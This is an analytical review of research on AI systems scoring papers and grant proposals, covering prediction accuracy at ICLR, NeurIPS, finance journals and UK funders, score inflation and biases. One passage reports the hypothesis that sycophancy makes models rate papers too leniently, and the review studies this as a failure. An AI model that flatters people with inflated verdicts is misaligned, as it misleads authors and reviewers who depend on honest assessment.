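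If an AI and a review panel disagree about a paper, its later citation count can't show which of them judged its quality correctly, because citations measure influence, which is also not the same as quality. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that panels' scores were a poor guide to what funded projects went on to produce.

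## Can AI scores tell which research papers will be accepted?

Two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same set of papers, which provides a benchmark for AI scores. One committee's average scores would predict the other's decisions with an AUROC of roughly 0.79, and even an ideal forecaster would reach only about 0.87. On recent machine learning papers, the best AI scores achieve AUROCs in that range. They do much worse at identifying the best of the accepted papers, and the evidence from other fields is thinner and less favorable. These results measure only how well AI scores rank papers, so an AI could do well and still overrate every paper.

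### Accepted and rejected papers at ICLR

The strongest results come from Georgantas, who tested his own commercial product, AIPR, on submissions to ICLR 2026. AIPR uses a general-purpose OpenAI model with no added training on past reviews or decisions. It gives the model about 2,200 words of reviewing criteria and has it score a manuscript for novelty, applicability, rigor, clarity and citations. A fixed formula combines the five scores, giving the most weight to novelty and applicability. In a second pass, the model checks its comments against the manuscript and searches a bibliographic index for missing references.

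AIPR's scores for all 300 submissions had an AUROC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.87) when it used GPT-5.4-mini, a cheap model. When it used the larger GPT-5.4 on 100 of the same submissions, the AUROC was 0.87 (0.79 to 0.93). Georgantas also gave GPT-5.4 a one-paragraph prompt that named the conference and asked for a score from 0 to 100 with a brief reason. Those scores had an AUROC of 0.80 on the same 100 papers. The gap of 0.07 between AIPR and the simple prompt could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and a sample of this size could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.10 or more.

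So most of the ability to rank papers came from the model, and an author who uploads a paper with a simple request may get most of the benefit. The longer instructions did make the scores steadier. When Georgantas graded ten papers repeatedly, the typical standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points for AIPR and 2.8 for the simple prompt. AIPR's scores also fell within a narrower range, which may explain part of this difference.

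Leakage probably doesn't explain the result. ICLR released its decisions after GPT-5.4's training cutoff, and the AUROC was 0.83 without the 70 papers that were online as preprints before the cutoff. AIPR's second pass searched a bibliographic index after the decisions were public, so it could have retrieved evidence that a paper had been accepted. But the simple prompt didn't include a search and still reached 0.80. AIPR's scores also weren't just a measure of length, since their correlation with word count was only 0.20.

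The table shows what happened to the 300 papers that AIPR graded with GPT-5.4-mini.

| AIPR score | Rejected in the sample (95% interval) | Orals in the sample | Chance of acceptance at ICLR's real mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 90% (80–95%) | 3% | 4% |
| 64–66 | 77% (64–86%) | 4% | 12% |
| 67–69 | 45% (32–58%) | 16% | 33% |
| 70–71 | 35% (23–49%) | 18% | 43% |
| 72–81 | 18% (11–27%) | 33% | 61% |

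The last column adjusts the earlier conversion to ICLR's acceptance rate for the oversampling of orals. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) counted 224 orals and 5,128 posters (ordinary acceptances) at the conference, so orals were about 4% of accepted papers there but a third of those in the sample. Weighting orals and posters by their real numbers lowers the top band's chance of acceptance from 63% to 61% and the AUROC by about 0.01, so the oversampling inflated AIPR's results only slightly.

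Withdrawn papers matter more, because the conversion treats them as failures that would have scored like the papers ICLR rejected, and they may well have been weaker. If none of the withdrawn or disqualified papers would have reached the top band, a paper in that band would have about a 73% chance of acceptance.

A user who converted AIPR's scores into the success rates in the table's last column would get a skill score of about 0.23, while the best possible score for NeurIPS is 0.35. The 0.23 is slightly inflated because the scores and the success rates came from the same papers. Low scores are the most informative. When GPT-5.4 did the scoring, ICLR had rejected all 15 papers in the lowest-scoring group, although half of the papers in the sample had been accepted.

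### AI scores that counted toward the decision

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reaches a less favorable conclusion about AI scores from the same conference. A detector labeled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews that people submitted to ICLR 2026 (21%) as fully AI-generated. On the 8,015 papers with at least one such review and at least one other review, the average score from the AI reviews predicted acceptance with an AUROC of 0.710. The average score from the other reviews, which people wrote with or without AI help, reached 0.822.

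The comparison gives the human reviewers an advantage because averaging more reviews reduces noise. Papers had about four reviews each, and the human average usually combined more of them than the AI average did. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap was less than half as large, at 0.798 for the human average and 0.751 for the AI average.

A deeper problem is that both kinds of score fed into the decisions. Suppose a conference accepted the papers with the highest average of four scores, and every score was random. Any one of those scores would still predict the decisions with an AUROC of about 0.73, because it helped to determine them. Real area chairs also read the reviews and use their own judgment, but the example shows that a figure of 0.71 doesn't demonstrate foresight. The AI figure could also be too low if area chairs discounted sensible scores because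 the reviews looked machine-written. The two figures therefore measure how closely the decisions followed each kind of review, and they are a poor guide to how well either would predict decisions it didn't influence.

In a small but cleaner test from the same paper, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new reviews of 60 of the submissions, and their scores could not affect any decision. GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with individual reviewers' scores, and Claude's had a correlation of 0.12. These correlations are weak, as the paper says. But two human reviewers' scores for the same papers had a correlation of only 0.14, so GPT-5.1 agreed with a human reviewer at least as well as another human did.

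The two models agreed with each other much more, with a correlation of 0.49, so an author who gets the same verdict from two AI assistants has less confirmation than it seems. This agreement between models also helps AIPR forecast ICLR's decisions. More than half of the ICLR papers with a decision had at least one AI-generated review, so AIPR was partly predicting the reviews of other language models. That advantage may not carry over to a venue where people write all the reviews.

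The Stanford Agentic Reviewer is a free tool that searches for related papers, scores a manuscript on seven dimensions, and combines those scores using weights fitted to 150 submissions to ICLR 2025. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng report that its combined score predicted acceptance for 147 other submissions with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for one human reviewer's score. They point out that the human score had an advantage because the decision partly depended on it. They don't describe any check for leakage, which is a concern because the tool searches the web and the decisions on the test papers were public.

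Jiang and Ng also report that the tool's score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two reviewers' scores. They suggest that the tool is approaching human-level performance, which here means the level of one reviewer rather than a panel. A perfect measure of a very large panel's opinion would have a correlation of about 0.64 (the square root of 0.41) with a single reviewer's score. The human benchmark also varies from year to year. Across all of ICLR 2026, the correlation between two reviewers' scores was only 0.18, probably because reviewers gave those scores before discussing the papers. Matching a human reviewer is an easier test when reviewers barely agree. The website shows its score only to users who select ICLR as their target, which is sensible because the formula was fitted to that one conference.

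### Choosing among accepted papers

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested whether AI scores can identify both the best papers and the worst. They had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on similar topics: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 accepted as orals. They removed any sign of the decision from the files and turned off web search. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none scored orals reliably higher than posters. GPT-5.4 and Claude each gave both groups a median score of 6, and Gemini gave both a median of 8. The human reviewers' average scores had a median of 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals.

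This comparison also favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers became orals. Each human figure is an average of several reviews, whereas each model gave a single score on a coarse scale, which produces many ties. On Georgantas's finer scale, orals scored slightly higher than posters. AIPR gave 72 or more to 56% of the orals in his sample and 41% of the posters, and the counts in each score band imply an AUROC of about 0.58 for telling the two groups apart.

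AIPR's scores also matched reviewers' average ratings better among rejected papers (a correlation of 0.29) than among accepted ones (0.11). The models' limitations only partly explain this gap. The NeurIPS committees also disagreed about many of the strongest papers, and an AI can't be expected to predict distinctions that a second group of experts would not have made. But ICLR reviewers did rate the orals as stronger than other papers, and the models mostly failed to detect what set them apart.

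### Why the studies disagree

The choice of papers can change the result more than the choice of AI. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) counted the comments an AI wrote about each paper, assuming that weaker papers attract more criticism. Using papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, they measured how often the weaker paper in a pair got more comments, counting ties as half, which is the same calculation as AUROC. Their best system, an open-source reviewing program running on GPT-5.5, scored 0.94 when the pairs came from the papers with the highest and lowest reviewer ratings. It scored only 0.66 when each pair contained an award, oral or spotlight paper and a randomly chosen rejected paper, though this figure is very uncertain (interval 0.40 to 0.89) because few papers were involved.

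The choice of papers in a test can greatly affect how accurate an AI appears. If an AI's scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings that decide acceptance, and both followed bell curves, its AUROC would be about 0.74 on a test that compared the top 27% of papers with all the others. The same AI would reach about 0.92 on a test that compared only the top tenth with the bottom tenth. A benchmark that leaves out the middle makes the AI look more accurate than it will be for authors with middling papers, who most need advice.

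| Study | What the AI had to tell apart | AI | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgantas | Accepted and rejected, ICLR 2026 | GPT-5.4 in AIPR | 0.87 |
| Georgantas | The same papers | GPT-5.4, one-paragraph prompt | 0.80 |
| *Stop Automating Peer Review* | Accepted and rejected, ICLR 2026 | AI-generated reviews that counted toward the decision | 0.71 |
| Jiang and Ng | Accepted and rejected, ICLR 2025 | Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 0.75 |
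| Nguyen and colleagues | Highest and lowest reviewer ratings | GPT-5.5, number of comments | 0.94 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Highlighted and rejected | GPT-5.5, number of comments | 0.66 |

Results also depend on the model. Averaged over all their comparisons, Nguyen and colleagues got 0.83 from GPT-5.5, 0.74 from Claude Opus 4.7, and between 0.60 and 0.62 from three cheaper models running in the same program. But a fourth cheap model, Grok-4.1-Fast, reached 0.80, so price doesn't reliably predict performance. The AI-generated reviews at ICLR came from whatever models reviewers used in 2025, which may be one reason those reviews did worse than GPT-5.4.

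Instructions can matter as much as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 in the reviewing program, which feeds a paper to the model one passage at a time, and 0.80 when a single prompt asked for all the issues in the paper. The gap may be exaggerated because Nguyen and colleagues selected the single-prompt result as the best of several. The studies also used different amounts of text. Nguyen and colleagues' systems read the first ten pages, while Georgantas supplied the entire submitted file. None of these studies isolates the effect of the input format.

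The tests also differ in the age of the papers. By the time GPT-5.5 read submissions from 2021 and 2022, the most successful had gathered years of citations and discussion, some of it presumably in the model's training data. This leakage could have raised Nguyen and colleagues' figures, especially the 0.87 that GPT-5.5 reached when comparing highly cited papers with rejected papers that never appeared anywhere else. The tests on ICLR 2026 papers don't have this problem.

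### Finance and accounting journals

Machine learning is unusual in publishing its rejected papers. Finance journals keep theirs confidential, so Lu and colleagues worked from conference programs. They had GPT-4o review each of the 276 papers four times with a short, plain prompt and averaged the scores. The base rate for reaching a top-three journal within two years was 6.5%. A score of about 84, one standard deviation above the average of 82, was associated with a 44% increase, to a chance of roughly 9%. If the scores follow bell curves, this effect corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, well below the ICLR results.

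Several differences could explain the gap. GPT-4o is much older than GPT-5.4, and a conference committee had already removed the weaker papers. Finance journals are also slow, so some papers counted as failures will still be accepted.

The AI's estimate does add information beyond the authors' track record. Lu and colleagues accounted for the authors' universities, their earlier publications in the same journals, and their experience as editors. GPT-4o's score predicted success among the 276 papers, while none of these factors did. The score seemed less informative for teams made up entirely of early-career researchers, who have the most to gain from an outside opinion. But only 30 papers came from such teams, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

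Of GPT-4o's separate scores, only correctness and exposition helped predict publication. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the referee guide that stresses importance before it scored the papers, the originality and significance scores still didn't help, and the overall score stopped predicting publication. When they repeated the original test with GPT-5, correctness was again the clearest signal. They conclude that language models can check whether research is correct but can't judge its importance.

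The data support a weaker version of that conclusion. Only 18 of the papers reached a top-three journal, so every estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference between the effects of GPT-4o's correctness and originality scores is just short of statistically significant. GPT-5's significance score had a positive effect more than half as large as its correctness score did, and the two effects can't be distinguished statistically. Lu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 41 accounting papers, five of which succeeded. Correctness again had the clearer effect, but the estimate for originality was positive and more than half as large.

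The ICLR results show a similar but weaker pattern. AIPR's novelty score was the least predictive of its four scores but still useful, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 to 0.78 for clarity, applicability and rigor. Some of its predictive power may have come from those other qualities. AIPR's four scores tended to rise and fall together, so a well-executed paper probably got some extra credit for novelty, whereas GPT-4o's originality and correctness scores for the finance papers were almost unrelated. Georgantas also read the reviews of papers that AIPR had overrated. In many cases the reviewers thought the contribution was too small. In others they had found a flaw that AIPR could not detect, because it can't run experiments or rederive proofs.

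Leakage is harder to rule out in finance, because an author's website may announce that a journal has asked for revisions long before the paper appears. Lu and colleagues tested for this with their questions to GPT-4o about each paper's publication status. They included the unpublished papers to see how often GPT-4o would wrongly label a paper published. Given the authors' names, it labeled about 10% of the papers published, slightly more often for papers still unpublished after two years than for those that had appeared. These answers look like guesses, and accounting for them barely changed the effect of the scores.

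Lu and colleagues also excluded one paper because GPT-4o named its journal correctly and the paper was already at that journal before the model's training cutoff. GPT-5's training data run to September 2024, after some of the papers had appeared. It named the right journal for four papers, and they excluded the two that were at the journal or online before that cutoff.

Such questions can detect only what a model can state. A model might have absorbed a well-known draft's good reputation without being able to say where the paper was published. This is a minor worry for GPT-4o, whose training cutoff came before every publication in the sample, and a larger one for GPT-5.

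### Guessing a journal's tier

Authors often want to know which journals to try, not only whether a particular journal will accept their paper. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, Shen, Wang and colleagues had five open models guess which quarter of a journal ranking each of 200 organ transplantation papers came from. There were 50 papers from each quarter. The best result was 35% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing.

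The models did much better when guesses one tier away from the right answer also counted as correct, and the best setting in the first round of tests reached 78%. But someone could get 75% without reading any papers by putting them all in the second tier, because only fourth-tier papers would be more than one tier away. The models mostly chose the two middle tiers, and one prompting method, which told the model to work through intermediate steps, put nearly every paper in the second tier. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the 78% mainly reflects this tendency to choose the middle tiers.

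The result is weak evidence about the assistants that most authors use today. The models were small or old by current standards, and three of the four prompting methods gave them only the abstract. Only the fourth method, which drew on the full paper, correctly placed any papers in the third tier. A journal's tier is also an unreliable measure of a single paper's quality, since prestigious journals publish some weak papers and minor journals publish some strong ones.

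The sample included only published papers, so the study tested whether AI scores could distinguish papers in leading journals from those in minor ones. It did not test whether they could identify manuscripts that no journal would accept, and the ICLR results suggest that AI scores are most useful for spotting the weakest work.

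## How far do AI systems overrate research papers, and why?

An AI can rank papers nearly as well as a second panel of reviewers and still tell almost every author that their paper should be accepted. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't detect this. Researchers can check for it directly by having a model fill in a conference's review form and comparing its average score with the human reviewers' average for the same papers.

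Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared human and AI scores for 50 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026, using the versions the reviewers had read. Human reviewers gave the papers an average of 4.3 out of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, each gave them 7.9.

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025) found an even larger gap in *Pre-review to Peer review*, which tested nine open models on the full text of papers with public reviews. The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, about 3 to 5 points above the human scores. The models rated their confidence at 8 to 9 out of 10 however large their errors were, so an author could not have used it to spot the inaccurate scores.

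AI systems sometimes give papers almost no low scores unless asked to. In *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) had a tool based on GPT-4o review about 27,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2025. With a neutral prompt that gave no hint of the desired verdict, only 35 of the reviews scored a paper below the acceptance threshold, and the most common score was 8, which the form defined as a clear accept. When they asked for a negative review, every score fell below the threshold.

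The wording of AI reviews is often just as generous. Fichtl and colleagues didn't require the models to recommend a decision, but 47 of Llama's 50 reviews contained phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" or "significant contribution". So did 21 of Qwen's reviews, 16 of GPT-5's, and 44 of the 192 human reviews. The AI reviews were on average at least four times as long as the human ones, which left more room for stock phrases. ICLR accepted 21 of the 50 papers, or 42%. It accepted at most 45% of the papers Llama praised with these phrases, so the praise was almost no help in predicting acceptance.

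### Weak papers gain the most

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, sorted ICLR 2026 submissions into groups by their human scores, which averaged 3.4 for clear rejects, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear accepts. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, read the text of the same papers without the authors' names and gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Their averages were close to the human average for clear accepts but more than 3.5 points too high for clear rejects.

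*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which benchmarked 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, also found that the models overrated weaker papers the most. In Akella and colleagues' tests, the average error was 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had scored at 3 or below, and about 0.6 to 1.0 points on papers they had scored at 7 or above.

This pattern can arise even if weak papers get no special leniency. A reviewer who gave every paper an 8 would be off by at least 5 points on the weakest papers and by very little on most of the strong ones. Luck also contributes, because sorting papers by their human scores puts those with unusually harsh reviewers in the bottom group. A second human panel would probably have scored them higher too. The agreement between the two NeurIPS committees suggests that a second panel would have put Alharbi's best and worst groups about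 2 points apart instead of 3.4. The models' scores for the two groups differed by at most 0.2 points, so luck explains only part of the pattern.

To deal with the problem of luck, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used one human review to judge each paper's quality and compared the AI scores with the remaining human reviews. GPT-4o's scores were nearly all 6 or 7, whatever the paper's quality. For papers written without noticeable AI help, its scores averaged 1.6 points higher than the human scores across a sample of ICLR 2025 submissions, but only 0.7 points higher among accepted papers.

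The same study suggests that people correct much of this leniency when they use AI to help write reviews. Reviews that a text detector flagged as AI-assisted scored such papers only about 0.25 points higher than other reviews did. The gap was 0.4 to 0.5 points for the weakest papers and close to zero for the strongest.

### What a constant can and cannot correct

Score inflation and range compression often occur together, but they do different amounts of damage. The scores that Fichtl and colleagues collected show why.

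| Reviewer | Average for accepted papers | Average for rejected papers | Difference | Correlation with human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 | – |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Subtracting 2.5 points from each of GPT-5's scores would bring its average down to the human level and leave the order of the papers unchanged. Subtracting 3.6 points from each of Llama's scores would also correct its average, but accepted and rejected papers would both get about 4.4, so the corrected score wouldn't help an author judge their own paper's chances.

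GPT-5's scores were also compressed. The gap between its average scores for accepted and rejected papers was little more than half the gap for human reviewers. Much of this compression is harmless because GPT-5's scores also varied less within each group. Measured in standard deviations, the gap was about 0.9 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for the human reviewers, who had an advantage because their scores influenced the decisions. A user with enough past scores could correct GPT-5's scores by spreading them out as well as shifting them. GPT-4o's scores for the finance papers were also tightly bunched, but they still helped predict publication.

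Compression loses information when papers of different quality get the same score, or when the differences between their scores become smaller than the model's random variation. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by having six models each review ten papers ten times. The typical standard deviation for a single paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If Gemini scored one paper a point higher than another, a second round of reviews could easily reverse the order.

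On some measures of agreement, a reviewer can do well just by keeping every score near the average. Macharla Vasu and colleagues took the average gap between a reviewer's score and the mean of the other human reviewers' scores, as a fraction of the scale, and subtracted it from 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a human reviewer. But judging by the spread of human scores in Fichtl and colleagues' sample, someone who gave every paper the same score, the human average, would also have reached about 0.88. A high result on this measure therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can tell stronger papers from weaker ones, though Claude's scores did separate accepted from rejected papers better than chance.

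### Is inflation fading with newer models?

The fairest comparisons give older and newer models the same papers and instructions. *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 137 manuscripts from a public dataset. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini each accepted more than 98% of them. The newer o3 and GPT-5 accepted close to 67%, about the same as the human reviewers.

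But all six models did extremely poorly on accuracy, precision (the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance) and recall (the share of deserving papers that the model accepted). Accepting the right number of papers is much easier than accepting the right ones. Humans accepted 67% of the manuscripts, so accepting everything would match their decisions 67% of the time, while accepting a random two-thirds would match them only about 56% of the time. Making a model less lenient without making it better at telling good papers from weak ones can therefore make its individual verdicts less accurate.

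In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers, depending on the conference. The newer GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point lower than human reviewers. The benchmark's samples contained a larger share of accepted papers than the conferences' real submissions, so Llama probably overrates a typical submission by even more.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted. Based on Fichtl and colleagues' averages, human reviewers would have given such a mix an average score of about 4.4.

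| Model | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8.02 |

The researchers told the models not to give vague or unconvincing sections the benefit of the doubt, which could have lowered the scores. But when they removed this and most of the other guidance in a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average rose only from 4.3 to 4.7. Qwen3-VL averaged about 8 both in this study and under Fichtl and colleagues' quite different instructions. The choice of model seems to affect scores more than the strictness of the instructions does.

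Other results fit the trend less well. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are only slightly older than the models in the table, on 60 ICLR 2026 papers. Their scores averaged 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. Either inflation fell sharply from one version to the next, or the reviewing program and its instructions made a large difference for those models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored accepted ICLR papers well above the human level in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study. The three highest averages in the table belong to open models, but at least some of those are older than the commercial ones, so age may explain part of the gap.

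So inflation has shrunk or disappeared in some recent commercial models, and GPT-5.5 may even underrate papers. But a model with a low average score can still judge individual papers poorly. When the researchers converted the scores into probabilities, GPT-5.5's Brier score was 0.243, barely better than the 0.250 from giving every paper a 50% chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose average was closer to the human level, did better, at 0.215.

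### Confident wording and polish

Language models may score papers too high partly because good prose raises their scores even when the research is no better. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested this by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of the 504 papers in a more confident and a more cautious style while keeping the scientific content the same. All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, by a ratio of 1.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 21% of the papers above the acceptance threshold only in their confident version, and 3% only in their cautious version.

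The models also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness and evidence, although the experiments were the same. But whether the English read like a native or non-native speaker's made little difference. The test could detect such a preference, since GPT-5.5 favored the native-style versions almost seven times as often as the others when the researchers told the models to give weight to style.

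Style can't explain most of the inflation. The confident versions scored only 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than the cautious ones on average, while many models overrated the original papers by 2 points or more. Most of the difference between the versions arose because the models penalized caution. The cautious versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals, and all six models scored them lower than the originals. Only two models scored the confident versions reliably higher than the originals, and by no more than 0.12 points. Some of the penalty may be reasonable, because heavy hedging can make a claim sound weaker. No human reviewers read the rewritten papers, so the study can't show whether people would have reacted differently.

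*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that automated rewriting also raised AI reviewers' scores, by 0.45 points on average, without improving the science. An author whose AI score rises by half a point after polishing a paper with AI therefore has little evidence that the paper's chances have improved.

### A preference for AI-written text

AI reviewers may also favor papers that AI wrote. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had a program write papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. An AI reviewer preferred the AI-written paper in 66% of pairs and the human-written one in 26%. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in AI scores, they chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3%.

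The human check covered only extreme cases, so it is weak evidence about the typical pair. The AI reviewer may have been rewarding the results as much as the writing. To save time, the program predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and invented results can be neater than real ones.

Sharma and colleagues looked for the same preference in real reviews and at first seemed to find it. AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, but gave other papers scores only 0.25 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points. However, AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest, and AI-assisted reviews were lenient toward weak papers in general. When the researchers compared both kinds of review of the same paper, the difference fell to 0.10 points, which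 could be due to chance. Among accepted papers, they found no clear preference.

AI reviewers seem to favor papers written with some AI help mostly because they are lenient toward weak work. It is less certain whether they favor papers written entirely by AI, but such a preference couldn't explain why they overrate papers that people wrote themselves.

*LLM-REVal* also reports a bias in the opposite direction. Human-written papers tended to get lower AI scores when their abstracts had more words about problems such as bias, risk and adversarial attacks. Some of these papers never reached the acceptance threshold after five rounds of AI-guided revision, though human reviewers had given them middling scores and ICLR had accepted one. Researchers who study a technology's flaws may therefore be judged too harshly, even by a model that overrates papers on average.

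### Author prestige

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) gave nine older models the same 252 papers with different details about the author. All nine favored authors from highly ranked universities more often than authors from lower-ranked ones. The models also tended to favor senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 papers at top venues over authors with none.

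However, changing the university left the score unchanged in 65% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the model and whether the paper had been accepted. The preference was easier to see in probability-weighted average scores, like those *TrustJudge* proposes. For accepted papers, one small model, Ministral 8B, reported a higher score for the version from the higher-ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons and for the version from the lower-ranked one in 1.5%. With weighted averages, those figures were 68.6% and 26.6%. These percentages count how often one version scored higher by any amount, so they don't show that the effect was large.

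Alharbi found no prestige effect in Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large. Changing the authors' affiliations moved each model's average score by less than 0.1 points. The results may be compatible, because an effect that is usually too small to change a whole-number score would barely change the average. Alharbi also used fictitious names for the low-prestige universities, and a model may treat an unknown institution differently from one it associates with low rankings.

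Prestige can't be the main cause of inflated scores, since Alharbi's two models gave clear rejects an average of at least 7.0 without any information about the authors. It could still affect an individual verdict, so removing names and affiliations before asking an AI for its opinion is an easy precaution.

### Missed flaws

A reviewer who doesn't notice a paper's flaws has little reason to give it a low score. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 papers, such as an abstract that contradicted the results table or a conclusion that reversed the finding. The two models tested caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check the claims against the evidence. In ordinary reviews, they missed every error that reversed the direction of a trend.

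When the models received the figures along with the text, they were worse at catching errors but gave higher scores. Half of the text-only reviews described figures the model had never received. Both findings suggest that the scores were based on a superficial reading. But Alharbi doesn't report whether catching an error lowered a paper's score, or how many of the errors human reviewers would have caught. Stronger models may also catch more errors.

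Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly by giving GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asking it to decide which to accept. It chose only 44 (19%), all of which were among the 107 (47%) that the conference had accepted. When GPT-4o reviewed papers itself, it had almost always given them a 6 or 7. Its leniency largely disappeared when people had already pointed out the flaws, so it isn't a general reluctance to reject papers. This fits the idea that missed flaws cause much of the inflation, although GPT-4o may have simply followed the reviewers' tone.

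GPT-5's results suggest that an AI system can find many of a paper's flaws and still overrate it. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, its reviews raised a median of 36 concerns per paper, compared with 11 in a human review. They covered 46% of the most serious concerns raised by human reviewers, about twice as many as Llama's or Qwen's reviews did. GPT-5 also inflated its scores less than those two models and ranked the papers better. But it still scored papers 2.5 points higher than human reviewers did, so it must have given too little weight to the problems it found.

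### Do the models have the wrong values?

Verma and Landrum instead blame the models' values. They gave their six models a standard values questionnaire, and all six put more weight on concern for others and openness to change than on tradition, security and personal success. The researchers argue that these priorities conflict with the values behind peer review. But GPT-5 and o3 had the same general profile as the models that accepted nearly everything, so that profile can't explain why those two accepted far fewer papers.

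Akella and colleagues suspect that sycophancy leads models to overrate papers, which is plausible for systems that companies train to please users. But their tests can't distinguish sycophancy from poor judgment, because the models were acting as reviewers and not responding to anyone who said they wrote the paper. A better test would change only whether the user claims to have made the work.

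## Can AI tell which grant proposals and startups will succeed?

A paper reports finished work, but anyone judging a grant proposal or a startup has to guess whether planned work will succeed, as well as whether it is worth attempting. There is also less evidence than for papers, because funders usually keep rejected proposals and reviewers' scores confidential. The main studies of grants compare AI scores with reviewers' scores, not with funding decisions.

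### UK research council applications

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had access to 2,267 applications to two UK public funders, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. All came from 2023 funding calls that were open to any topic. The funders' parent body required the researchers to work in a secure computing environment with no internet connection, so they could not use commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and instead tested six small and medium-sized open models.

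The researchers also had only the vision section of each application, which explains what the project is for, and the approach section, which explains how it would work. The human reviewers read about the team, ethics and costs as well. Each model scored each application up to ten times under differently worded instructions, and the researchers averaged the results.

Of the models tested, Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed most closely with the human judges, who were reviewers and panelists. Reviewers are outside academics who each assess individual proposals, and panelists sit on the committee that ranks the shortlist. The table gives average rank correlations over the four funding calls.

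| Human judge | Correlation with Gemma's score | Correlation with another judge of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Average of the reviewers | 0.26 | – |
| One panelist | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Average of the panelists | 0.17 | – |

Gemma therefore predicted one reviewer's opinion slightly less well than a second reviewer would. After the standard correction for random errors, the estimated correlation with the average verdict of many reviewers is roughly 0.38 for Gemma and 0.49 for a single human reviewer. Averaging ten attempts helped Gemma, but unlike the reviewers, it did not read the whole application.

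The comparison with panelists looks much worse for Gemma, but it is less fair. Panelists saw the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement with each other comes from information Gemma didn't have. They also scored only proposals that had survived the first round, which are harder to rank because they are more similar in quality. Agreement between panelists also varied by funder. Two panelists' scores had a correlation of about 0.5 in engineering, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in the social sciences. Gemma's scores also matched panelists' scores better in engineering.

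Thelwall and colleagues calculate that someone who chose between two proposals by picking the one with the higher Gemma score would agree with the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a funder backed the quarter of proposals that reviewers rated highest, and both Gemma's and the reviewers' scores followed bell curves, Gemma's AUROC for predicting which proposals were funded would be about 0.63. That is close to GPT-4o's result on finance papers and far below GPT-5.4's on machine learning papers.

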